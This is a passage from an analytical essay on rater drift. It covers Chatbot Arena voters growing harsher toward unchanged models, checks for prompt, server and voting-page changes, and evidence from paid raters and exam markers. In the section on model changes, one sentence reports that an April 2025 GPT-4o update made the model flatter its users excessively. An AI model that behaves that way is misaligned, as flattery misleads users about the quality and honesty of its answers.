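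Growing carelessness among voters can look like growing strictness. A voter who clicked at random on Arena's four buttons would choose "both are bad" a quarter of the time. If attentive voters choose it less often than that, more random clicking will raise that option's share. But as Chen and colleagues point out, more random clicking will also push the stronger model's share of decisive votes towards one half, and that did not happen in 2024.

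Labels about harm raise a different problem, because raters' moral views can change with the news or public debate. After a widely reported case of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, people might reject answers they would have accepted a month earlier. The change could last for years, as a habit might, and affect new recruits as well as experienced raters. However, it should mainly affect labels on the subject of the debate. If raters also become stricter about spreadsheet formulas and holiday plans, a change in moral views is unlikely to be the reason.

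Moral judgments can shift within an hour or so, without any public debate. The reviewers in Levari and colleagues' experiment became stricter about ambiguous research proposals because clearly unethical ones had become rare. A trend in harm labels could therefore come from a change in people's principles or in the examples they see. Showing raters the same mix of examples in every period would rule out the second explanation.

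### When the model really did change

Users who complain that a chatbot has got worse are sometimes right, because companies can update a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou provided the best-known evidence that this matters when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers dropped from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

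In April 2025, OpenAI released another unpopular update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company withdrew it within days, so ratings of "GPT-4o" collected that spring cover more than one model.

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has meant to change it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems that run its Claude models had degraded some answers during August and early September. One fault sent requests to the wrong kind of server and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

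Faults like these usually begin on a particular date, affect one company's models, and end when engineers fix them. Habit, by contrast, should gradually lower the scores of many unchanged models, including those from companies that had no faults.

Saved answers provide a more direct test. Suppose a developer saved a chatbot's answers to 500 prompts last year. It can give the chatbot the same prompts today and have raters compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. If the model has got worse, raters will prefer the old answers. If the raters have only become stricter, they will show no preference, but they will give both sets lower marks than last year's raters gave the old answers.

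A frozen model isn't deliberately updated, but faults in the servers and software around it, like Anthropic's, can still affect its answers. A dated version can give worse answers in August than in July because a company has moved it to new hardware. Anyone who studies votes on frozen models therefore has to check for changes in how companies ran them, as well as in visitors' prompts and the voting page.

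## Unchanged models judged over fifteen months on Chatbot Arena

Some chatbots stayed on Chatbot Arena for months after their developers had fixed them at one version. Visitors kept judging them without seeing their names while better models joined the site. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test whether people became harder to please. If a model hasn't changed and voters don't know which one it is, neither an update nor its reputation can explain harsher judgments. The remaining possible explanations are the voters, their prompts, and how the site ran the models and collected the votes.

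### Which votes they used

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research organization that then ran Arena, released a log of about 1.8 million votes so that others could reproduce its rankings. For each vote, the log includes the two models, the verdict, the time, a code for the voter, and some facts about the prompt, such as its language and length, but not the text of the prompt or answers. Chen and colleagues used votes from 1 May 2023 onward, starting two days after the "both are bad" button first appeared.

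Of the 129 models in the log, 106 counted as frozen. These were 33 dated versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and 73 models whose developers had published the weights. The other 23 were excluded because a name like gemini-pro could refer to different versions at different times. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs in which both models were frozen.

As mentioned earlier, they treat "both are bad" as a threshold. A voter chooses it when

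max(qA, qB) < r

where qA and qB are the qualities of the two answers as the voter perceives them, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. In terms of the gap formula for scores, a rising reference level pushes r up.

When raters notice more flaws, the perceived qualities qA and qB fall, which affects a vote the same way as raising r. Chen and colleagues therefore can't use the log to tell closer reading from a higher standard. They could, however, look for signs of harder prompts or badly run servers, which would also lower qA and qB.

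### Comparing each pair with itself

The overall share of rejections is a poor measure of voters' standards because the models on the site keep changing. Suppose that in 2023 every vote is on a weak pair of models, and voters reject both answers 30% of the time. By 2024 they have become stricter and reject that pair 40% of the time. But half the votes are now on a stronger pair, which they reject 20% of the time, so the overall share is still 30%.

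Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing votes on each pair only with other votes on the same pair. Their regression gives every pair its own baseline and estimates one monthly change for all of them. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate, was 0.18. It would have been 0.07 if they had ignored that votes in the same week tend to be harsh or mild together.

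The rise is also visible without a regression. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. Rejections rose in all fourteen, and their combined rejection share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. These pairs included some of the strongest of 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, as well as pairs of small open models.

The direction of the change is more certain than its speed. At 1.71 points a month, rejections would have risen by almost 26 points in 15 months. But when Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and half of all votes were on pairs whose matchups spanned about two months or less, so the 1.71-point rate comes mostly from many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs whose matchups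 spanned at least six months, mostly open models from 2023, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

### What happened to the choices

The extra rejections mostly replaced votes that favored one answer, and the share of those votes fell by 1.62 points a month. The share of ties fell by only 0.09 points a month, with a standard error of 0.22. This is slightly surprising, since a stricter voter should also reject some pairs of mediocre answers they would once have called a tie. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 0.4 points a month, which is what we would expect if ties had lost votes in proportion to their share.

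When voters chose one answer, they picked the stronger model's about two thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues left out pairs whose ratings were less than 20 Elo points apart, because that gap is too small to meaningfully call one model stronger. In 2024, the stronger model's share of these votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the seven and a half months of data from that year, the share could have risen or fallen by up to about 2 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

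In the 2024 votes, people picked out the better answer as often as before, but they more often found it unacceptable. This is evidence against the claim in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026) that people had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

Choices look less stable in the earlier votes. During 2023, the stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below. Only about 105,000 of the votes date from before 2024, and the first months covered a small set of early models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But we would expect a fall if more casual visitors had replaced careful early enthusiasts, and rejections were already rising in those months. The evidence for stable choices therefore comes mainly from 2024. Even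 then, the figure is an average over many pairs, and opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

### Prompts, servers and the voting page

Chen and colleagues repeated the main estimate in 28 ways. The monthly rise was positive every time and statistically significant in all but one. The table shows some of these results.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Average share of "both are bad" | Change per month, in points |
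|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 17.1% | +1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's content and the conversation's length | 17.1% | +1.57 |
| Easy single questions in English | 14.7% | +1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 13.0% | +1.41 |
| Models with published weights | 23.2% | +2.12 |
| Models with stable answer lengths | 11.9% | +1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 17.1% | +2.61 |
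| Within periods between any changes to the page | 17.1% | +1.03 |
| Last week of the log removed | 16.9% | +1.56 |

Adjusting for the prompts' subject and difficulty and for the conversation's length lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The adjustment was needed because unchanged models would have failed more often if visitors had moved from easy questions to hard ones. It used the log's flags for code and mathematics and its seven tags for features that make a prompt demanding, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. LMSYS had one AI model assign all the tags afterwards, so they mean the same thing in both years. The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 points in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

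Tags describe prompts only crudely. A request for a ten-line script and a request for a whole program can both count as complex code. All the prompt features in the log together explain only 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. To estimate how much the missing details could matter, Chen and colleagues used a method that compares unmeasured features with measured ones. Under the method's usual assumptions, the unmeasured features would have to be 36 times as closely tied to the trend as the measured ones to account for it. But those assumptions also imply that even a perfect description of the prompt could explain little of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, the unmeasured features would have to be only 2.7 times as closely tied to the trend.

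The best check would compare votes on the same prompts in both years. The log marks some prompts that visitors submitted very often, and votes on those gave almost the same rise, 1.61 points a month. But there were few such votes, and the standard error was 0.96, so this was the only estimate that was not statistically significant, and it adds little evidence. The mix of frequent prompts could also have changed, which can't be checked because the log doesn't identify individual prompts.

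A company can give a frozen model new hidden instructions or a shorter limit on its answers. Such changes often alter answer length, so Chen and colleagues tracked it for 40 frozen models, holding the opponent and the length of the prompt constant. Only eight passed their test of stability. For example, Llama 3 70B's answers grew by 5.9% a month, while one GPT-4 version's answers shrank by 4.0% a month. The answer lengths of two older GPT-4 versions hardly changed in more than a year.

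Pairs of stable models had a smaller rise of 1.16 points a month, which seems to be because voters rejected these pairs less often to begin with. Relative to each group's average rejection rate, the monthly rise was about 10% for the stable pairs, 11% for the dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, 9% for the open models and 10% overall. The smaller rise in points is therefore weak evidence that changes on the servers caused about a third of the drift. This check would still miss a fault that made answers worse without changing their length.

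**The voting page.** LMSYS published the site's software, so Chen and colleagues could date 56 changes to the voting page, 11 of them major. The average shift in rejections at the major changes, whether up or down, was 1.6 points, the same as at 36 dates with no major change nearby. Only two of the shifts were statistically significant, and both were downward. The dates have some error because programmers may have recorded a change before visitors saw it.

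Estimating the trend only within the periods between changes to the voting page gave less consistent results. The rise was 2.61 points a month between major changes but 1.03 between changes of any size. Many of the shorter periods lasted only a few days, which is very little time to detect a gradual drift. The voting page probably didn't create the trend, but the disagreement between these estimates is another reason not to treat 1.71 as a precise rate.

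On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, rejections jumped by 8.7 points and daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500. The change was too sudden to come from voters' habits shifting across the whole site, so it must have had another cause, perhaps the arrival of a different group of voters. Leaving out that final week lowers the monthly rise to 1.56 points.

### The same voters and the newcomers

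Chen and colleagues compared the same voters' votes over time to check whether the rise came only from a change in who was voting. The log has 24,508 voter codes with votes at least a month apart, which make up 6% of the codes but account for 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. Within the same code, rejections of a given pair rose by 1.90 points a month, so the overall rise can be explained without a change in who was voting.

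Voters might still differ in their tastes for particular models, so a stricter comparison used only cases in which the same code had judged the same pair more than a month apart. In these 11,642 votes from 1,292 codes, the rise was 2.30 points a month (standard error 0.68). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 and 3.6.

Practice on the site accounts for some of this. In any given month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from less experienced people. But rejections within the same code still rose by 1.50 points a month after adjusting for each voter's number of earlier votes.

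Newcomers also became harsher. Chen and colleagues compared the first recorded vote from each code across arrival dates. With each later month of arrival, newcomers were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to do so than one in May 2023. The rise among all voters over the same period was 17.8 points, so roughly two thirds of the extra strictness was present before people had cast a recorded vote.

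Both results depend on the voter codes, which LMSYS derived from network addresses. Many people at a university or an office can share one address, so some of the "same voters" may be different people. Someone who votes from home and then from a café gets two codes, so some of the "newcomers" may be regulars. These errors might make the two groups look more alike than they are. They would not create a rise in both groups if neither had become stricter, but they make it harder to tell how much of the rise comes from each group.

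### Subtracting the drift

If every model's rejections rise together, the rise for some models can be subtracted from the rise for others. Suppose that between January and April, rejections rise by 7 points for pairs that include Claude 2.1 and by 6 points for all other frozen pairs. Claude 2.1's adjusted rise is then 1 point.

Chen and colleagues made this adjustment for the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months. For each model, they measured the drift using only pairs that did not include it. Before the adjustment, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting worse, with an average rise of 1.40 points a month. The adjustment reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

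This is good evidence against the idea that companies had separately let their models decline, since a fault at OpenAI would not make voters reject pairs of open models from other developers. It is weaker evidence about the voters themselves, because if they had started asking harder questions, all the models would have done worse at once, and the same subtraction would have removed the effect.

### How well habit formation fits

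Habit models predict that raters will judge a frozen model more harshly as other models improve, and that choices between two frozen models will stay about the same. The 2024 votes match both predictions. The study also suggests how strong the habit is, how fast it forms, and whose experience it depends on.

If habit strength, α, is 1 and models improve steadily, people should reject the latest models as often as they rejected earlier ones. Arena's overall figures roughly fit this prediction. The average rating of models in the site's battles rose by 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024, so a model drawn from the later battles should score about 78% against one drawn from the earlier ones. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

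The rejection rate for frozen pairs rose by 17.8 percentage points. If the same rise applied to every pair, voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected only about 3% of the pairs on the site in August 2024, instead of 20.6%. By this rough calculation, better models would have eliminated most rejections if standards had not risen.

An α near 1 would be well above the 0.6 that Zhou's survey suggests for spending, and the Arena figure may be too high. The monthly share of rejections ranged from 13.8% to 20.6%, with the highest share in August 2024. The log covers only the first two weeks of that month, including the unexplained jump on 7 August. If the log had ended in a month with fewer rejections, the share would have appeared to fall as the models improved, and the estimate of α would have been below 1.

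It is harder to work out how quickly voters' standards adjust, because a frozen model's steady monthly loss is the same whether people adapt quickly or slowly. The best clue is how people voted just after seeing a strong model. Arena chose the models in each battle, so these voters had not sought the strong model out. If standards jumped after each good answer, the next vote should have been harsher. Instead, the chance of a rejection fell by 0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09) for every 100 Elo points of added strength in the better model from the previous battle. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's votes only with that voter's other votes, the fall was 0.25 percentage points, which is still small.

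One battle has very little effect, but this doesn't show that people adapt slowly in calendar time. Allowing for chance, the first of these estimates is compatible with an effect toward harsher judgment of up to about 0.07 points per 100 Elo. Over the whole period, rejections of frozen pairs rose by 7.32 points for every 100 Elo the average model gained. If habit caused all of that rise, a single battle could have closed at most about 1% of the gap between the voter's reference level and the quality they were seeing. At that rate, half the gap would close after 70 battles. An occasional visitor might take a year to see that many, while someone who uses chatbots all day could read as many answers in a week.

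The strict newcomers must have acquired their standard outside their recorded votes. The simplest explanation is that they had already used ChatGPT or another assistant elsewhere, which would still be an internal habit. An external habit would also fit, if they expected more because of what they had heard about the latest models from friends or the news. The log doesn't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations. Later arrivals may also have been more demanding people from the start.

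The drift is hard to attribute to better models because the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.99 with calendar date. Anything else that grew steadily between 2023 and 2024 would fit the votes just as well, including closer reading by voters, public scepticism about AI, or more ambitious prompts that the tags failed to capture.

If people's expectations respond to news of a new model, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, rejections of older models should jump when a new leader appears. Rejections of frozen pairs did jump by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024. But they fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo took the lead in April, and they barely moved when new leaders arrived in November 2023 and July 2024. The fifth arrival coincided with the odd week in August. One clear jump in five arrivals is weak support for the expectations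 theory. Slow habit formation is consistent with the missing jumps, but it doesn't explain the one in May.

Experiments could settle more of this than further analysis of the log. Chen and colleagues propose one much like the test for habit described earlier. People would use either stronger or weaker AI and then judge the same answers, with a follow-up to see whether any difference lasts.

### Votes since August 2024

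The study appeared only in November 2026 and has received press coverage but apparently no scholarly reply. Newer Arena votes complicate the claim that α is close to 1.

The log ends a month before OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the conference talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) showed how often Arena voters rejected both answers in battles between the top 25 models from 2023 to early 2026. Before reasoning models, voters rejected both answers in 17% to 20% of these battles. The rate dropped to around 12% once o1 had come out and has since fallen to roughly 9%. For software prompts that Arena classed as expert work, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Mathematics also improved a great deal, but creative writing improved less, and medicine,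 finance and law changed little.

If models had improved steadily and habit had continued to cancel all of that progress, these rates should have stayed flat. They may have fallen because α is below 1, so that better answers keep some of their credit. Progress may also have sped up, which would make rejections fall for a while even if α were 1. Standards could have kept rising throughout. Gostev suspects that they did, and describes some of the ups and downs within categories as a contest between people's expectations and the models' performance.

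Gostev's rates are not directly comparable with the frozen-pair results, because both the models and the prompts changed. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports large increases in hard prompts and coding prompts. Such prompts would normally raise rejections, so the fall in Gostev's rates may understate the models' improvement.

The voting page also changed. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation with two new models after voting, and about 30% of votes under this design come from these follow-ups. When a visitor rejects both answers, each new model's conversation starts with one of the rejected answers, so a poor answer in one round could affect the next vote. Anyone comparing rejection rates across this change would do best to use only the first vote in each conversation.

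A very different estimate also seems to contradict the idea of a treadmill. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes to calculate how much value people get from chatbots beyond what they pay. That value rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025, or about $37 to $53 a month for the average user. The lower figure assumes that people pick the best model for every prompt, and the higher one assumes that they stay with a single company.

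But Caoui estimated people's tastes from their choices between answers, then applied the same tastes to the models available in each year, so the result measures how much better off a person with a fixed standard would be. If people's standards rose over the year, they would have felt less of the improvement, and a calculation based on side-by-side choices would not show this. The dollar amounts also depend on a separate survey, which put the value of chatbots to the average US user at $98 a month in 2024.

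Arena could repeat the frozen-pair analysis on votes cast after August 2024 to find out how standards changed. If α is near 1 and faster progress explains the falling rejection rates, raters should have become harsher on frozen models even faster than before. If rejections of frozen models rose more slowly than the newest models improved, raters give some lasting credit for progress.

Judging unchanged models over time requires models that stay on the site for a long time, and Singh and colleagues found that few do. Of the 243 public models they tracked up to April 2025, Arena had quietly stopped showing 205, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The surviving models may not be typical, since models with published weights were more likely to disappear.

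The newer releases fill one gap in the original log, because LMArena published the full text of about 140,000 conversations from its 2025 sample, along with the votes. Researchers could show the same answers to new raters in later years and see whether they reject answers that earlier voters accepted. Because the models and prompts would stay constant, researchers wouldn't have to guess from tags whether the questions had become harder.

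## Paid and expert raters

Arena's visitors grew harsher towards unchanged chatbots, but nobody hires them, trains them or checks their votes. Developers also buy labels from people who work to written instructions and can lose the work if they do it badly. Habit formation describes a rater well only if four premises hold:

- The rater experiences answers as a user does, so an answer can please or disappoint them.
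- The answers the rater meets set their reference level.
- The label reports how satisfied the rater is.
- Nothing pulls the rater's standard back once it has moved.

All four are plausible for a volunteer who asks a chatbot a question out of curiosity. Most of them are weaker for professional raters, but the one about exposure could be stronger.

### Do they experience answers as users do?

Someone paid to judge a cover letter isn't applying for the job, so a poor letter does them no harm. Some instructions bring the rater's position partly closer to the user's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, participants read two answers and chose the one they would prefer to receive. The instructions did not tell them to favour the more personal answer. Raters who follow instructions like these report how they would react as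 users, including any effect of what they are used to.

It may not matter much whether raters need the answers. In Helson's adaptation-level theory, people call a weight light after lifting heavier ones, even though they have no use for any of them. If standards for chatbots move in the same way, a rater who is bored by every answer could still become stricter. The economists' version of habit doesn't apply to such a rater, because it depends on a user's needs.

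### What sets their reference level?

Paid raters may adapt faster than anyone else because they can read hundreds of answers from the newest model, sometimes before its public release. Meta's raters, for example, read answers from *Llama 2* before it was released.

By a rough calculation, raters who make more comparisons could adjust their standards much faster. On Arena, one battle closed at most about 1% of the gap between a voter's reference level and current quality. If the true figure is a tenth of that, a rater who compares 50 pairs a day for 30 working days would close 78% of the gap, while a visitor who votes 20 times over the same six weeks would close 2%.

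However, paid raters also see poor answers, because developers ask them to compare unfinished versions of a model and to try to provoke bad behaviour. A rater who spends half the day reading poor answers could therefore become more lenient than an ordinary user of the finished product.

Subject experts may judge AI answers by a standard that doesn't come from AI. A doctor, for example, can compare a medical answer with what a competent colleague would write. If that standard stays at 80 while models improve from 50 to 70 to 90, the difference between the models and the standard goes from −30 to −10 to +10, and the doctor's scores reflect all of the progress. But the standard could also rise as more doctors write with AI, since the colleague's work would then improve along with the models.

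### What does the label report?

Written criteria, like the checklist that Amazon's translators used, can replace "are you satisfied?" with narrower questions. The answer to whether a translation leaves out a sentence should not change from year to year, but ratings of its fluency can drift because they depend more on what the translator has come to expect.

An expert's judgements can also be stable in one respect and unstable in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the chain of causes. When the reader repeated the task months later, the boundaries fell in much the same places, but the labels differed in every myth. The new labels followed much the same sequence as the old ones but started one step apart. We can't estimate how fast chatbot raters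 drift from one person's reading of ancient myths, but the result suggests that checking only the easier half of a task can miss drift in the other half. Testing this reader on boundaries alone would have missed the change in labels.

Raters have even more discretion when they score on a broad scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which paid participants scored chatbots' answers. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers selected cases of inconsistent ratings, so their examples don't show how common inconsistency is. They attributed only one of the cases, about 2%, to instability in a genuine preference. Most of the others would therefore be poor evidence that anyone's standards had risen.

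### What pulls a standard back?

Examination companies have elaborate procedures for keeping markers to a standard. Palermo describes one in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study of English tests that about 1.7 million US students took in spring 2017. Markers first studied a scoring guide and sample responses for each mark, then practised and received feedback. To qualify, they had to match the experts' marks on at least seven responses in a set of ten, and they had two attempts. They failed a set if they gave any response a 0 where the experts had given it a 2, or the reverse.

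The checks continued after training. About 5% of the responses markers saw were benchmarks that experts had already scored, mixed in so that markers could not recognize them. A second marker independently scored another 15%. Supervisors then reread the work of markers whose results looked wrong and gave them feedback.

We can add such checks to the habit model as a second pull on the reference level:

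h(t+1) = h(t) + λ(q(t) − h(t)) + κ(s − h(t))

Here s is the official standard, and κ is the share of the gap between the rater's reference level and that standard that feedback closes each month. If quality rises by g a month and s stays fixed, the reference level eventually rises by

gλ/(λ + κ)

a month. In the earlier example, with g at 2 and λ at 0.2, an unchecked rater's reference level rose by 2 points a month. If κ is 0.6, it rises by 0.5. Checks therefore slow the drift to a quarter of its former pace but don't stop it. In practice, supervisors would probably notice the widening gap and give more feedback, or dismiss the rater.

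This works only if the official standard stays fixed. An examination board wants a given mark to mean the same thing every year, but an AI developer may want this year's model judged by this year's expectations. If the developer's experts revise the benchmark scores whenever a better model appears, the checks will lead raters to apply a rising standard, and the labels will shift by the company's choice.

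Supervisors can also spread their own interpretation of the rules. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, by Baird and colleagues, studied 567 exam markers in 110 teams and found that the team a marker trained in affected their accuracy. According to Palermo's review, the team accounted for 8% to 16% of the variation in accuracy, depending on how the company monitored its markers. Palermo found only small differences between teams in the US tests, where every team had the same standardized training.

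Training seems to make new markers more accurate. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (Choi and Wolfe, 2020) found that new essay markers became more accurate with experience on average, although some improved more than others. An extra training session raised accuracy by about 6% on the calibration essays that markers had to pass before starting work. It had less effect on the essays used to monitor them later, apparently because calibration had already screened out the less accurate markers.

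Published accounts of labelling for language models describe lighter arrangements. Cohere's *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the annotators were established staff who attended an introductory session and could ask questions on Slack. They discussed ambiguous cases, which helped them apply the same standard across languages. Each task had three or four annotators, but most examples received only one rating. Discussion can keep annotators consistent with one another, but it won't stop them from becoming stricter together. With only one rating for most examples, it is also hard to tell whether low scores come from a strict annotator or from poor answers.

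In the contract Lambert describes, most of the calibration happens in the first weeks. That would catch raters who misunderstand the instructions, but it could miss later changes in their standards.

If a company keeps hiring raters, someone comparing its early and late labels could also easily mistake a change in the workforce for a change in standards. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, annotators recruited later through the paid-research site Prolific passed fewer quality checks in training and took longer. The researchers didn't know why, and in later studies they recruited everyone at once.

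### How steady are professional markers?

Exam marking is a useful comparison because trained people are paid to make absolute judgements of written answers. Hidden benchmarks let researchers compare each mark with a fixed expert mark.

As a group, markers seem to stay equally accurate over a few weeks. Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 markers had given to benchmark responses. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 0.15 away from the expert's. The group did not become more or less accurate over time, although individual markers varied considerably from day to day.

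Palermo measured the size of each error and not its direction, so a marker who went from slightly lenient to equally harsh would look unchanged. But the errors were small from the start and should have grown if markers had generally become harsher, so the results are reasonable evidence against a large shared drift. They cover a short period, since the average score was given only 16 days after the marker's first.

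Accuracy depended much more on the response than on the marker. Some responses were harder to score, partly because of measurable features of the text. Markers' results in the qualifying test predicted their accuracy, but their education and previous scoring experience did not. Similarly, when a new model gives subtler answers, a developer's labels might become less reliable even though its raters work exactly as before.

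English markers in 2008 also showed little average drift. The University of Bristol's 2009 report *Changes in the severity of marking* compared their marks with those of an expert panel in a national writing test for 14-year-olds. Most changes in average severity over successive checks were not statistically significant. The exception was the shorter writing task. New markers started 0.9 of a mark harsher than the panel on this task, and experienced markers started 0.4 harsher. By the fifth check, new markers had become more lenient by half a mark and experienced markers by a quarter, which brought both groups closer to the panel. The markers knew which work was being used to check them and could lose their jobs if they marked it badly, so they may have been more careful than usual.

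Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, also studied whether markers' severity drifts and whether experience matters. Palermo's review reports that novices, experienced markers and team leaders in that study were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways over time, but individual markers' accuracy fluctuated significantly. Such fluctuations largely cancel out in the average when hundreds of people mark an exam, but they matter more to a developer who relies on three or four specialists.

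Markers can also drift towards each other. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severe a group of essay markers were in five successive periods of a Californian exam. Harsh markers became milder and lenient ones stricter, so both moved towards the mean. If all the markers were instead getting used to better and better essays, their mean severity would change. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback reduced drift by giving information about severity to the leaders of the markers' tables, who passed it on. The comparison with a control condition failed, apparently because the leaders' knowledge had spread to that condition, so the study doesn't show whether feedback works.

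Evidence covering several years is more mixed. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes an analysis by Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge of three rounds of a multi-state US programme, from 2016 to 2018. Marking was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short English answers. For essays, it became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final result by less than one point, on scales of 432 to 582 points.

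That small figure is reassuring for students, but some kinds of mark may have been less stable than others. A final result combines many questions, so harsher marking of one can offset more lenient marking of another. A reward model trained only on the drifting trait would not benefit from that offsetting. Measurement Incorporated also has an interest in showing that scores are stable, because it is a scoring company.

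In Finland, experience made raters of a spoken Finnish test slightly more lenient. *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, by Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, used records from 2009 to 2019 covering 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to become inconsistent, which the researchers link to losing contact with the community of raters. Freelance raters of AI models may also come and go between projects.

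Classroom observers drifted much more. Jodi Casabianca, J. R. Lockwood and Daniel McCaffrey analysed nearly two years of observers' scores for lessons taught by 458 US middle-school teachers. The quality of teaching changed little, but the observers' severity changed a great deal in their first days and kept changing throughout the study, despite their training and a detailed scoring guide. They also grew further apart, unlike the Californian essay markers. Even so, these trends were a modest source of variation in scores compared with observers' errors on particular lessons and the lasting differences between observers.

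Steady exam marks don't refute the habit model, because we would expect them whether or not markers form habits. None of these professionals had to judge work that improved as fast as chatbots have. The essays at the end of a marking season are about as good as those at the start. In the habit model, an unchanged item loses marks only because everything else improves, so the expected loss here is zero, even for a rater with very strong habits.

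Habit would affect marking mainly at the beginning, while a marker's reference level adjusts to the typical script. A teacher used to an able class would mark too harshly at first and then become more lenient. The new English markers followed this pattern, but feedback on the official standard could explain it equally well. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by moving experienced markers from a strong group of candidates to a weak one, with the same benchmark scripts hidden in both.

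### Do money and experience help?

People can make fewer errors when accuracy affects their pay. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied loan officers from Indian banks with an average of ten years' experience. In each session, an officer judged, in random order, six real applications that banks had already processed. The experimenters randomly assigned officers to one of three pay schemes, shown here in rupees. A "good" loan was one the borrower had repaid without defaulting.

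| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject a loan | Fall in approvals after an approval, all officers | Fall among officers with middling approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 points | 23 points |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | Not significant | 5 points |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | Not significant | 5 points |

Loan officers on flat pay were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved another, even though the applications came in random order. The effect was much weaker when officers were paid for accuracy.

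The same study found similar errors in other professions. US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The effect was stronger among judges with less than eight years' experience. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike. The researchers think people expect runs of similar cases to end sooner than they do, although they can't rule out that a good case makes the next one look worse.

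These are sequence effects, which depend on the last one or two cases, whereas habit builds up over many. Arena's voters became harsher over months without showing sequence effects, so a pay scheme could remove those effects without affecting habit.

The scheme would also be hard to copy in practice. The experimenters could pay for accuracy because they knew what had happened to each loan, but most preference labels have no such outcome to check against. A company could instead pay raters a bonus for agreeing with their colleagues, but if most raters' standards had risen, those who had kept to the old standard would lose money. Paying people to be consistent also didn't prevent the shift in Levari and colleagues' experiments with coloured dots.

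Trading experience can remove a different bias. People randomly given one of two similar objects tend to keep it, even when they could swap it for the other. John List found in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market did not do this. This could be because people without the bias are more likely to become dealers, so List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, gave people market experience in an experiment. The experience alone could remove the gap between what people would pay for an object and what they would accept to give it up.

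This is somewhat relevant to loyalty to a familiar chatbot's style, which also involves reluctance to give something up. A rater who has worked with dozens of models might be less attached to any one of them. But in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard suggest that inexperienced people hold on to objects mainly because they are unsure about the process of trading. A rater who picks answer A or B doesn't trade anything, so experience may have no such uncertainty to remove. The trading experiments also concern ownership and don't test whether long exposure to better goods makes people harder to please.

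### Judging the same thing twice

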